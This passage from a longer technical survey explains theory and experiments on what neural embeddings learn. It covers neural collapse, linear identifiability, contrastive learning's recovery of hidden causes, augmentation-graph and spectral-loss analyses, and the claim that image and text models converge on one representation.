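Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), however, argued in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse carries over to new images and even to new classes, which would explain why classifiers trained on many classes can learn new ones from a few examples. Hui and colleagues reply that this doesn't meet their definition of test collapse, which must occur for a training set of any fixed size. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), the theory predicts small errors on new classes if the original task had enough classes and enough images of each.

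These results are compatible. Two collapsed classes leave only one direction in which images can differ, while 1,000 classes leave 999. A new kind of animal can then differ from other new kinds in how much it resembles each original class, provided its embeddings don't all fall on one of the original points.

More recent work suggests why less collapsed networks may transfer better. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small language models on artificial data with one-hot labels such as "red circle" and "red square". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar embeddings, although the labels did not encode these similarities. With enough training and capacity, the similarity faded and the embeddings approached a simplex ETF.

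## What a perfectly trained model must have learned, 2020 to 2021

Neural collapse happens on data with one correct label per input. Two other theorems apply to more kinds of data. Both show what a model's embeddings must look like if its probabilities are exactly right, whatever the network or training method. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) compares two such models. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) compares one such model with the hidden causes of its data, which requires stronger assumptions but leads to a stronger conclusion.

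### Two models with the same probabilities

Suppose a model has an embedding f(x) for each input and a target vector g(y) for each answer, and calculates probabilities with a softmax:

P(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all answers y′)

A second model has vectors f′ and g′ with the same number of dimensions, M, and gives every answer the same probability after every input. To compare the two models, we pick one answer y₀ as a reference and subtract its log probability from that of another answer. The sum in the denominator cancels:

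log P(y|x) − log P(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models, so the right sides must be equal too:

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Using M different answers for y gives M equations of this kind. If D is the matrix whose rows are the M differences g(y) − g(y₀), and D′ is its counterpart in the second model, the equations become

D f(x) = D′ f′(x), or f′(x) = D′⁻¹D f(x)

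The matrix D′⁻¹D doesn't depend on x, so a single matrix converts all of one model's embeddings into the other's.

The proof requires D and D′ to be invertible, which means there must be M answers whose embeddings differ from the reference answer's in M independent directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 answers, including the reference. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum. A ten-class classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings fails the condition because it has at most nine independent differences.

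Roeder and colleagues state a similar result for the target vectors. Strictly, it holds only for the differences between them, because adding the same vector to every g(y) leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The same equations connect the embeddings to co-occurrence. If a contrastive learner fits its data perfectly, the left side is PMI(x,y) − PMI(x,y₀). For a predictive learner, it is that difference plus log P(y) − log P(y₀). An embedding is therefore the fixed matrix D⁻¹ times a vector of M such values, all from the input's own row of the co-occurrence table, so it recovers those values up to a linear map.

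In the four-word language, the log ratio of *ski* to *beach* is log 4 = 1.386 after *snow* and −1.386 after *beach*. A one-dimensional model can fit this by placing *snow* and *ski* at 1 and *beach* and *surf* at −1, with the two groups' target vectors 1.386 apart. Another model can place them at 5 and −5, with target vectors 0.277 apart. In one dimension, the matrix relating the two models' word positions is a single number, here 5, so the positions can differ only by a constant factor.

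### Which models it covers, and how close they come

The softmax formula describes image classifiers, language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and BERT, which fills in missing words. It also describes contrastive predictive coding, where the answers are the candidates in a batch. Roeder and colleagues exclude word2vec because it passes each score through an extra nonlinear function. But a small change to the proof covers word2vec's logistic loss. Two models that give a pair the same probability of being real must also give it the same score, so we can stack the scores without subtracting a reference.

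Real models are trained on limited data and never fit it perfectly. To see how close they come to the perfectly trained case, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of embeddings as correlated as possible. An average correlation of 1 means that a matrix converts one set into the other.

Their simplest test was built to satisfy every condition. The data were points in a plane, each with one of 18 labels, and the embeddings had two dimensions. After about 4,000 training steps, the embeddings of two networks with different random starting weights matched almost perfectly up to a linear map. On CIFAR-10, pairs of contrastive networks learned to match a patch from the top half of a photograph to one from the bottom half. The 64-dimensional embeddings of the two networks in a pair grew more similar with longer training, more data,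 and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192).

Roeder and colleagues also ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared every pair of models at four layers. Embeddings from the last layer, the only one the theorem covers, were much more strongly correlated across models than those from the three earlier layers. This supports the theorem but goes beyond it, because the four models differ in dimension. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) has since derived approximate guarantees for earlier layers.

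### Dimensions that affect no probability

When the diversity condition fails, part of the embedding can be arbitrary. Suppose a model of the four-word language has two dimensions, with target vectors (0.693, 0) for *snow* and *ski* and (−0.693, 0) for *beach* and *surf*. The model gives the right probabilities if the first coordinate of the embedding is 1 for *snow* and *ski* and −1 for *beach* and *surf*, whatever the second coordinate is. One perfect model can therefore put *snow* and *ski* at the same point while another puts them far apart, although their rows in the co-occurrence table are identical.

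Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues extended the theorem to such cases and to models with different numbers of dimensions in *All or None* (2024). They proved that two models give the same probabilities if and only if a linear map connects the parts of their vectors that affect the probabilities. These parts have the same number of dimensions in both models (one in the example), because that number depends only on the probabilities.

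This helps explain why researchers find the same linear structures in different language models. Marconato and colleagues consider a text followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, multiplying the text's embedding by a matrix and adding a fixed vector gives the part of the embedding of the text and question together that determines the answer. A linear classifier can then predict the answer from the text's embedding alone. If one model has this property, so does every other model that assigns the same probabilities, as long as the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect those probabilities.

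Parallel vectors are less robust. In many models, the step from *easy* to *easiest* is parallel to the step from *lucky* to *luckiest*. Within the part of the space that affects the probabilities, the steps are parallel exactly when

log [P(easy|s) / P(easiest|s)] = β log [P(lucky|s) / P(luckiest|s)]

for every preceding text s, with the same non-zero β. This is a regularity in the probabilities, so every equivalent model has the parallel steps in that part of the space. In the other dimensions the steps can point anywhere, so the complete vectors may be parallel in one model but not in another. The result doesn't explain why language has such regularities. Four random strings of letters with proportional log ratios would form parallel steps too.

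### When predictions are only nearly equal

Separately trained models never assign exactly equal probabilities, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions lead to nearly equivalent embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they do not always. The usual measure of how much two models' predictions differ is the KL divergence, the extra cross-entropy from using one model's probabilities when the other's are true. The KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.998, 0.0015 and 0.0005, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.0011, but the log ratio of the two unlikely answers, the kind of quantity the linear-map proof relies on, changes from 1.10 to −1.10.

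Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models by rearranging clusters of embeddings together with their target vectors. Longer target vectors make both models more confident, which lowers the KL divergence between them without moving the embeddings. Making the target vectors six times as long reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

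With one-hot labels, the loss only requires the wrong labels to be improbable, and it hardly matters which wrong label is the most probable. Two classifiers can therefore both have almost no loss and still have very different embeddings. Complete neural collapse would prevent this difference, because swapping two corners of a simplex ETF only reflects it.

Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with embeddings of two dimensions, too few for ten classes to form a simplex ETF. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The networks' test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average correlation between their embeddings was 0.55. This shows that models with similar losses can have different embeddings, but the two networks' predictions also differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

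Nielsen and colleagues used a stricter measure of the distance between two models, based on how much the gaps between the models' log probabilities vary across inputs and answers, after rescaling. Under some further conditions, a distance of at most ε guarantees that the dissimilarity of the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and dissimilarity runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match. With 768 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. On small artificial tasks, wider networks tended to have both smaller distances and more similar embeddings.

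The choice of measure matters in practice for distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved a similar guarantee for differences between logits, the scores before the softmax. A student model that minimises KL divergence can match its teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's embeddings. In their experiments, students that matched logits preserved these concepts better.

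### Hidden causes on a hypersphere

The linear-map theorem relates the embeddings of two perfect models to each other, but not to anything in the world. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore assumed that an unknown function produces every observation from a vector z of hidden causes, and that different values of z always produce different observations. For a photograph, the causes might include an object's position, colour and lighting.

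They also made two assumptions about how the causes are distributed. The causes are spread uniformly over the unit hypersphere in N dimensions, and the partner z′ in a positive pair follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution around z:

p(z′|z) = exp(κ z · z′) / C

This is the hypersphere's version of a bell curve. A higher concentration κ puts partners closer together, and κ = 0 makes them independent. With κ = 1, the probability density at z is e² ≈ 7.4 times as high as at the opposite point of the sphere. C makes the probabilities add up to one, and by symmetry it is the same for every z.

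Under these assumptions, PMI has a very simple form. If S is the surface area of the hypersphere, the density of a random cause is 1/S everywhere, so

PMI(z,z′) = log [p(z′|z) / (1/S)] = κ z · z′ + log(S/C)

PMI is therefore κ times the dot product of the causes, plus a constant. On a circle with κ = 1, the constant is −0.24, so PMI is 0.76 for identical causes, −0.24 for causes at right angles and −1.24 for opposite ones. The PMI of two observations equals that of their causes, since the unknown function only relabels the causes and PMI doesn't depend on labels. The co-occurrence table has infinitely many entries, but dot products of N-dimensional embeddings can fit it exactly, up to the constant that InfoNCE leaves free.

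### From InfoNCE to the causes

With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE splits into an alignment term and a uniformity term. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that when the causes are uniform, the two terms add up to a cross-entropy plus a constant. If h(z) is the embedding of the observation that z produces, the model's implied distribution of partners is

q(z′|z) = exp(h(z) · h(z′)/τ) / C_h(z)

Here C_h(z) makes the probabilities add up to one. The cross-entropy is lowest when q equals p. Taking logarithms of both gives

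h(z) · h(z′)/τ − log C_h(z) = κ z · z′ − log C

The proof gives all embeddings the length √(τκ). When z′ = z, the first term on each side is then κ, so C_h(z) must equal C. These constants cancel for every other pair as well, which leaves

h(z) · h(z′) = τκ z · z′

The first proposition in Zimmermann and colleagues omits τ, so it is correct as written only when τ = 1. Unit-length embeddings fit exactly only if τ = 1/κ.

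If an encoder preserves dot products in this way, its embeddings must be a rotation or reflection of the causes, apart from scale. The N causes that lie along the coordinate axes have embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other, so these embeddings form a new set of axes. The dot products of h(z) with them imply that its coordinates along the new axes are those of z, multiplied by √(τκ). The encoder has therefore undone the unknown function, up to that transformation, without being given the causes in training.

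Roeder and colleagues' argument reaches the same conclusion more quickly. The causes, multiplied by √(τκ), would be a perfect set of embeddings, so a matrix must convert them into the embeddings of any other perfect encoder. Because both members of a pair share the same encoder, that matrix can only rotate or reflect. On this view, the theorem's extra strength comes from assuming that the PMI of the data is already a dot product of the causes.

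### Tests with known causes

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten-dimensional causes, using a random invertible network as the unknown function. They trained an encoder on pairs of observations and measured how much of the variation in the causes a linear regression on the embeddings could explain (R²). R² was 66.98% for the raw observations and 99.71% for an encoder trained directly on the true causes.

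| Data | R² of contrastive encoder |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold, κ = 1 | 99.42% |
| Pairs more concentrated than the model assumes, κ = 10 | 99.86% |
| Pairs follow a Laplace distribution instead | 99.91% |
| Causes spread unevenly over the sphere | 99.02% |
| Causes in unbounded space, with a distance-based loss | 98.13% to 98.76% |

The first result is striking because positive pairs with κ = 1 are only slightly closer than random ones, with an average cosine of about 0.10 in ten dimensions. The other rows show that the method also works when some of the assumptions are false.

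Recovery fails when the causes as a whole are more concentrated than the partners of a single anchor. Zimmermann and colleagues gradually concentrated the causes around one point of the sphere, and R² stayed high at first but dropped sharply once they passed this threshold. They explain that the model can then no longer distinguish positive pairs from negative ones.

A high R² also doesn't mean that each coordinate of the embedding represents one cause, because a rotation mixes the coordinates. To recover individual causes, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the dot product with other measures of similarity. They proved that if the causes fill a bounded region such as a box, some distance measures determine the axes up to order and direction. Ordinary straight-line distance doesn't, because rotations leave it unchanged. To test the result, they paired each coordinate with a cause and averaged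 the correlations. In a box, the averages were between 98.6% and 99.9%.

With an unbounded encoder output, the score fell to between 44% and 60% whenever the true or assumed distribution of pairs was normal. A normal distribution looks the same after rotation, so nothing in the data or the loss identifies the right axes. Two other distributions, also with unbounded output, gave 98.6% and 99.9% when the assumed distribution matched the true one. Recovering the individual causes therefore requires some knowledge of how the pairs arise, while recovering them up to a linear map often does not.

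Results were weaker on images. Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 250,000 pictures of an object, using ten causes to control its position, rotation, colour and lighting. A contrastive encoder with a suitable box-shaped space reached an R² of 96.73%, compared with 5.25% for the raw pixels. With standard InfoNCE and unit-length embeddings, R² was 65.74%. It fell to 45.51% when the positive pairs were altered views of the same picture, as is usual for contrastive image models.

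### When some causes never change within a pair

Altered views may do badly because they leave some causes unchanged. A colour filter never rotates the object in a picture. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem. For contrastive learning to recover the geometry of the causes, it requires that any anchor can have a partner from any region of the sphere where causes occur. This is also called a diversity condition, but it concerns the pairs in the data rather than the target vectors. In terms of co-occurrence, it rules out a PMI of minus infinity. The von Mises–Fisher distribution satisfies it because its density is positive everywhere.

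Suppose the causes consist of a part u that is always the same for both members of a pair and a part v that varies. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that the correct arrangement of causes then no longer has the lowest loss. If we shrink v slightly from that arrangement and rescale the embeddings to length one, partners move closer together because they differ only in v, and the alignment term improves in proportion to the shrinkage. The uniformity term barely changes because it is already at its minimum, so the total loss falls. A more flexible encoder doesn't help because it can represent the distorted arrangement just as well.

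They tested this with causes on an ordinary sphere and five ways of turning them into observations. The table shows R² for a general-purpose network, except in the last column, where the encoder had a structure designed to invert the process.

| How causes become observations | All causes vary | One coordinate fixed | Fixed, corrected loss | Fixed, special encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
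| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Different rotations in different patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Fixing one coordinate ruined recovery in most cases, even when the observations were the causes themselves. An encoder that kept only the fixed coordinate, in its original order, would have an R² of about 0.33. Most of the results are lower, so the encoders seem to have scrambled that coordinate as well. This is the same problem as swapped images, because points with different values of u never form a positive pair. The spiral's average of 0.72 is less reliable than the others because its results varied widely between runs.

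The corrected loss draws the negatives for each anchor only from points with the same u. The correct arrangement then has the lowest possible loss if κ = 1/τ, but so do other arrangements, because the loss never compares points with different values of u. For example, an encoder could fold one half of the sphere onto the other, which would lose the sign of u but keep v. Its R² would be about 0.67, close to the measured values. The correction is also hard to apply to real data because nobody knows u, so Zaliaduonis and colleagues present it mainly as a theoretical tool.

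The special encoders did well because their structure excluded most of the wrong arrangements. Zaliaduonis and colleagues looked for the same effect on CIFAR-10 with three networks of similar size. A linear classifier was most accurate on embeddings from a convolutional network, followed by those from a vision transformer and then those from a plain network that treats the image as a list of numbers. The gap between the convolutional and plain networks was moderate when the views combined cropping with many other changes, and it grew substantially without cropping. The causes underlying CIFAR-10 images are not known, so the experiment measures how useful the embeddings are and gives only indirect evidence of whether they recover those causes.

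## Overlapping views as the co-occurrences of images, 2021 to 2026

If no two photographs in a dataset share a crop, every pair of different photographs has a PMI of minus infinity. The PMI table then contains no information about which photographs show dogs, yet contrastive learners trained on CIFAR-10 tend to place photographs of dogs near each other.

### The argument that image learners don't need PMI

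Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, conclude that good image embeddings don't depend on learning PMI. To match the PMIs of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, scores would have to range from log 50,000, or 10.8, for views of the same photograph down to minus infinity for views of different photographs. Unrestricted dot products can approach this range, while cosines stay between −1 and 1, yet learners that use cosines produce better embeddings. Bizeul and colleagues ran one such learner, the widely used SimCLR, which is trained with InfoNCE, at a temperature of 0.7. This limited its largest probability ratio to e^(2/0.7), or about 17, times its smallest, but a classifier trained on its embeddings still recognised 67.4% of CIFAR-10 images.

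They add that better estimates of mutual information haven't produced better embeddings, and that some methods without negatives outperform InfoNCE despite having no obvious connection to PMI. One of these is VICReg, which pulls views together while keeping the embedding coordinates varied and uncorrelated.

In Bizeul and colleagues' explanation, each photograph has a content, and each view adds a style, such as a position or a colour. Contrastive losses gather the views of a photograph at one point and spread these points out, which discards style. They tested this by comparing contrastive models with SimVAE, which also has to reconstruct each view from its embedding. SimVAE was better at predicting hair colour in portraits, but it recognised only 51.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The loss of style doesn't favour their explanation over PMI, because a style chosen independently for each view doesn't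 affect the PMI table either. If every photograph gets its own point, their explanation also leaves open why two dogs end up closer together than a dog and a lorry.

Bizeul and colleagues assume that different photographs share no views. They point out that mapping co-occurring items to one point would be a mistake for words, because different words share contexts. The dispute is therefore largely about whether different photographs share views.

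### A graph of all possible views

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, look for this overlap in the population, meaning all the photographs the dataset could have contained. Cropping, blurring and colour changes can turn photographs of two similar dogs into the same view. HaoChen and colleagues treat every possible view as a node in an "augmentation graph", where the link between views a and b has weight P(a,b), the probability that a random photograph produces both.

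Images of two very different French bulldogs may share no view, but a chain of images of other French bulldogs, each similar to the next, can connect them. Images of a husky and a Birman cat almost never share a view. The graph therefore has many links within classes and few between them. A graph built only from the photographs in a dataset would have almost no links.

HaoChen and colleagues designed a loss that extracts the structure of this graph, the spectral contrastive loss:

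−2 × average of f(a)·f(b) over positive pairs + average of (f(a)·f(b))² over independent pairs

Writing s for the score f(a)·f(b), a pair's share of the loss is

−2 P(a,b) s + P(a)P(b) s²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score, s = P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b)). InfoNCE's best score is the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant. Views that never occur together have a ratio of zero, so perpendicular vectors can represent them. The infinite values in Bizeul and colleagues' argument come from taking the logarithm.

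We can also see what happens when there are too few dimensions to match every ratio. Completing the square turns the pair's share into P(a)P(b) times the squared error of s, plus a constant. Such weights usually make low-rank factorisation hard, but these are products of one number per view, so we can move them into the vectors. With u(a) = √P(a) f(a), the total loss becomes

sum over all pairs of [ P(a,b)/√(P(a)P(b)) − u(a)·u(b) ]² + constant

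This is ordinary least squares, so by the Eckart–Young theorem the best k-dimensional solution consists of the top k eigenvectors of the normalised co-occurrence table P(a,b)/√(P(a)P(b)), each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Dividing row a of this solution by √P(a) gives the embedding f(a). Applying the same rotation to every embedding leaves the loss unchanged.

The procedure makes both views of a photograph independently and in the same way, so this table is a Gram matrix. It therefore has no negative eigenvalues, unlike the PMI table of the four-word language, and one set of vectors is enough.

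### Four photographs in two classes

Suppose there are only four photographs, of a terrier, a bulldog, a tabby and a Siamese cat, and four possible crops, one typical of each animal. Cropping the terrier gives its own typical crop with probability 0.7, the bulldog's with probability 0.2, and each cat's with probability 0.05. The other photographs follow the same pattern. Two crops of a random photograph are then both the terrier's with probability 0.134, compared with 0.0625 for independent crops, a ratio of 2.14. The full table of ratios is:

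| | terrier | bulldog | tabby | Siamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **terrier** | 2.14 | 1.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| **bulldog** | 1.14 | 2.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| **tabby** | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.14 | 1.14 |
| **Siamese** | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 2.14 |

Dividing every entry by four gives the normalised table. Its eigenvalues are 1 for the flat pattern, 0.64 for dogs against cats, and 0.25 for each of the two patterns that separate animals of the same kind. With two dimensions, the best embeddings are (1, 0.8) for both dogs and (1, −0.8) for both cats. Their dot products are 1.64 within each class, which is the average of the original entries 2.14 and 1.14. Across classes they are 0.36, which matches the original entry exactly.

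Overlap between photographs gives the correct grouping a lower loss. Swapping the bulldog with the tabby raises the loss from −1.41 to −0.91. If every photograph produced only its own crop, all four eigenvalues would be 1, and any two patterns would be as good as any others. The loss would then be −2 whether the terrier was grouped with the bulldog or with the tabby.

### What the graph guarantees for classifiers

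HaoChen and colleagues prove that a linear classifier works well on these embeddings if views rarely cross between classes. The error of the best possible classifier that sees only one view is α. In the example, α is 0.1, because a dog produces a typical cat crop 10% of the time. This classifier's answers form a pattern on the graph, with 1 for dog crops and 0 for cat crops. Two views of one photograph get different answers with probability at most 2α, so the pattern changes little across the graph's links.

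Patterns with small eigenvalues change a lot across links, so they can make up only a small part of the classifier's pattern. If all views are equally common and γ is the largest eigenvalue that the embeddings leave out, a linear function of the embeddings can reproduce the pattern with a mean squared error of at most

α / (1 − γ)

With two dimensions, γ is 0.25 and the bound is 0.13. The actual error is zero, because the contrast between dogs and cats is one of the two patterns the embeddings keep. Averaging the predictions over many crops of a photograph then identifies every animal correctly.

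The general theorem replaces 1 − γ with a measure of how hard it is to cut the graph into pieces. If the graph has m well-connected clusters, the guarantee requires more than 2m dimensions. A class can consist of several clusters, such as different breeds of dog, because a linear classifier can combine them.

The spectral loss also performs well in practice. After 800 passes through the data, a linear classifier on its embeddings reached 92.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.18% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.60% and 63.88% for SimCLR. On ImageNet, after 100 passes, it reached 66.97%, while four other methods ranged from 66.5% to 68.1%.

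### The positive-pair kernel

*Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) extended this analysis to other contrastive losses and called the table of probability ratios the positive-pair kernel. A kernel is a similarity measure that can be written as a dot product of vectors, possibly very long ones. Since PMI is the logarithm of the ratio, this kernel is the exponential of PMI. The spectral loss approximates the kernel with dot products, while InfoNCE and the logistic loss approximate it with exponentials of dot products. InfoNCE determines the kernel only up to its usual free constant.

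Johnson and colleagues describe the kernel's eigenfunctions with a random walk. From a view, the walk picks a photograph according to how probable each photograph is given that view, then moves to another view of the same photograph. An eigenfunction assigns each view a number whose average after one step is the eigenvalue λ times its current value. In the four-photograph example, assign +1 to dog crops and −1 to cat crops. A step from a dog crop leads to a dog crop with probability 0.82 and to a cat crop with probability 0.18. The average is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which is the eigenvalue for the distinction between dogs and cats.

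If we scale an eigenfunction so that its average square is 1, the average squared difference between its values for two views of a photograph is 2 − 2λ. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues λ therefore change least between views, so they are useful for tasks in which the answer hardly depends on how we crop the photograph.

Suppose all we know about a task is that the answer's average squared change between views is at most ε. Johnson and colleagues prove that the top d eigenfunctions are then the best d-dimensional basis for linear prediction in the worst case. The largest possible squared error from leaving out the rest is ε/(2 − 2λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue left out. With two dimensions in the four-photograph example, this is 0.67ε. If different photographs share no views, every photograph has its own eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, and leaving out any of them removes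 the bound on the error.

They tested whether trained models recover the eigenfunctions, using two artificial tasks for which they could calculate the exact kernel. One task used points on a grid, and the other used random pixels from handwritten digits. Several kinds of model succeeded with enough tuning. Recovery was worse with fewer output dimensions, and when models left out a constant that shifts all the scores, as SimCLR normally does. It also got worse when each view contained more pixels, because views of different digits then overlapped less.

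These results partly answer Bizeul and colleagues. Johnson and colleagues found that a method for computing the same eigenfunctions closely resembles VICReg when trained on positive pairs, so a method without negatives can still depend on co-occurrence. But they also support the view that the embedding that estimates co-occurrence most accurately isn't necessarily the most useful, since SimCLR works well without the constant that improved recovery.

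### When views hardly overlap

Saunshi and colleagues object that views may overlap too little for these guarantees to help. Without overlap, shuffling the photographs' embeddings leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, so a low loss doesn't indicate how useful the embeddings are. They also show that a little overlap isn't enough. If a classifier can match views to their source photographs with 0.5% error, and there are many more photographs than dimensions, the largest eigenvalue left out is at least about 0.99, which makes Johnson and colleagues' worst-case error at least 50ε.

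Saunshi and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 found an error below 0.5%, but it measures overlap only within a dataset. The augmentation graph covers the whole population, which contains many more similar photographs, so it may be much better connected than the test suggests.

Even so, a learner is trained only on the dataset, so its network must generalise in the right way from those photographs. HaoChen and colleagues' theorem for finite datasets therefore assumes a network of limited complexity that can represent the best embeddings. They note that without this assumption, the dataset would have to contain exponentially many photographs for its graph to resemble the population's.

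Saunshi and colleagues found that the choice of network matters for text too, as their experiment with added pixels had shown for images. They used news articles on four topics, and each view was an article with a random 30% of its words removed. A simple model that averages word vectors identified the topic of about 90% of the articles, although its contrastive loss was somewhat higher than that of more complex models. A transformer reached a very low loss but couldn't separate the topics.

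In another version of the experiment, each view was half of an article, and both the transformer and a recurrent network failed. Both did well once the full article was also a possible view. This surprised Saunshi and colleagues, because adding the original text should, if anything, reduce overlap.

"Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases" explains how the architecture helps when the encoder is linear. Its artificial inputs are lists of plus and minus ones, and each view randomly shrinks the numbers that don't affect the label. A linear encoder can't undo the shrinking because it can't compute signs. Between two views of an input, the correlation is 1 for the numbers that determine the label and 0.75 for the others, so the linear encoder learns the useful numbers first, even though no two inputs share a view.

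In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) extended the theory to other networks of limited capacity. Such a network recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This helps explain why embeddings can work with far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters, a case the earlier guarantee doesn't cover. More data can't always replace a suitable architecture, and it didn't help in Zaliaduonis and colleagues' experiments with causes that never vary within a pair.

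### Predicting what a network learns from image statistics

We can calculate which patterns a simple enough network should learn. Antonio Torralba and Yair Weiss did this in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, published in 2026. They wanted to know why contrastive learning works with crops, blurring and colour changes, which seem to have little to do with recognising objects, and why it works even when the training images are random noise.

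They use a version of InfoNCE based on distances and limit the average squared length of the embeddings to 1. For Gaussian embeddings y and very large batches, its alignment and covariance terms are, up to a constant,

t × average of |y(view) − y(image)|² − ½ log det(Σ + εI) − ½ trace(Σ(Σ + εI)⁻¹)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, I is the identity matrix, t is the inverse temperature and ε = 1/(2t). The first term measures alignment. The other two are lowest when the embeddings are "white", meaning they vary equally in every direction. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached almost the same accuracy with this loss as with InfoNCE.

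The theory assumes that image statistics are the same everywhere in an image. Any image is a sum of sinusoids, which are regular stripes of different widths and directions. In large images with uniform statistics, the strengths of different sinusoids are nearly independent and close to Gaussian. Torralba and Weiss found that this held approximately for CIFAR-10 and for artificial noise. When it holds, a dataset's average power at each frequency is enough to predict the best weights for a simple network.

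Suppose views differ only in brightness, contrast, mild blur and a shift that wraps around the edges of the image. Shifting an image this way doesn't change its power at each frequency. An encoder can therefore reach the lowest possible loss by measuring the power at a few suitable frequencies, dividing each by its average over the dataset, and scaling the result to length one. But any choice of suitable frequencies gives the same loss, so there's no reason to expect the result to help recognise objects.

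Noise added to the views changes the measurements more at high frequencies, where natural images have less power. The network should therefore learn quantities that vary little between views but a lot between images. This is the same principle as Johnson and colleagues' eigenfunctions, restricted to what the network can compute. An algorithm called waterfilling then divides a fixed amount of variance among the frequencies in small steps, each going to the frequency where it lowers the loss most. The weakest frequencies get none, and the rest get similar amounts. This partial whitening makes the network most sensitive to medium frequencies.

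Torralba and Weiss compared these predictions with networks that had a single convolutional layer of 256 filters, trained on six artificial datasets and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When the views were shifted crops, the filters became sinusoids on every dataset, and the networks' sensitivity to each frequency was similar to the prediction. Training on noise images was most useful for recognising CIFAR-10 photographs when the noise had a power spectrum close to that of CIFAR-10, which helps explain why training on noise can work.

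The theory was less successful for the views that practitioners use. With flips, crops of varying size and shape, and stronger colour changes, the filters responded to small local patterns instead of sinusoids spanning the whole filter. These filters were more useful for recognition. For most of the simpler views, the trained networks did about as well as partial whitening of the raw pixels, which needs no contrastive training and gave 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

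Even with the simpler views, a lower loss didn't always mean better embeddings. On CIFAR-10 with shifted crops, accuracy peaked after about 100 passes through the data and then fell, while the loss kept decreasing and the filters moved to higher frequencies.

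## The claim that images and text lead to one table, 2024

Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that contrastive learners should find the same co-occurrence table whether they train on images or text, because both are observations of the same world. They predict that the embeddings of different neural networks will converge as the networks improve. They call the endpoint the platonic representation, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows of objects on a cave wall.

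### From events to one Gram matrix

The argument starts with an idealised world of separate events that occur in sequence. In each modality, such as vision or text, an event always produces the same observation and different events produce different ones. A contrastive learner with a single encoder trains on pairs of observations that fall within a set time window.

The learner's best scores are PMI plus a constant. One-to-one observation only renames the events, so it doesn't change any joint probability, and the PMI table for images is the same as the one for text. If f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, and x and y are the image and text of an event, then

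f(x_a) · f(x_b) − c_image = PMI(a,b) = g(y_a) · g(y_b) − c_text

The two Gram matrices therefore differ only by a constant, which cancels when we calculate distances. In both models, the squared distance between the embeddings of events a and b is

PMI(a,a) + PMI(b,b) − 2 PMI(a,b)

Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances have the same arrangement, up to rotation, reflection and shift. Suppose each word of the four-word language had one photograph. An image learner would put the photographs of snow and skiing at one point and those of the beach and surfing at another. The squared distance between the two points would be 2.77, the same as for the words, even though the learner was never trained on text.

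### Whether dot products can match the table

With a single encoder, a learner can fit the PMI table exactly only if adding some constant to every entry removes all the table's negative eigenvalues. This is impossible in some worlds, such as one where day and night alternate and the window covers one step in each direction. Huh and colleagues' definition counts each event as its own neighbour, so the neighbours of a day are itself and two nights. The probability ratio is 2/3 for day with day and 4/3 for day with night. The squared distance between the vectors for day and night would have to be 2 log(2/3) − 2 log(4/3) = −1.39, but a squared distance cannot be negative.

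Observing the same world every hour solves the problem. Twelve hours of day now have 36 neighbours, only two of which are hours of night, so the ratios become 17/9 and 1/9, and the squared distance is 2 log 17 = 5.67. PMI is easier to fit when the world changes slowly compared with the window, because events then mostly co-occur with themselves.

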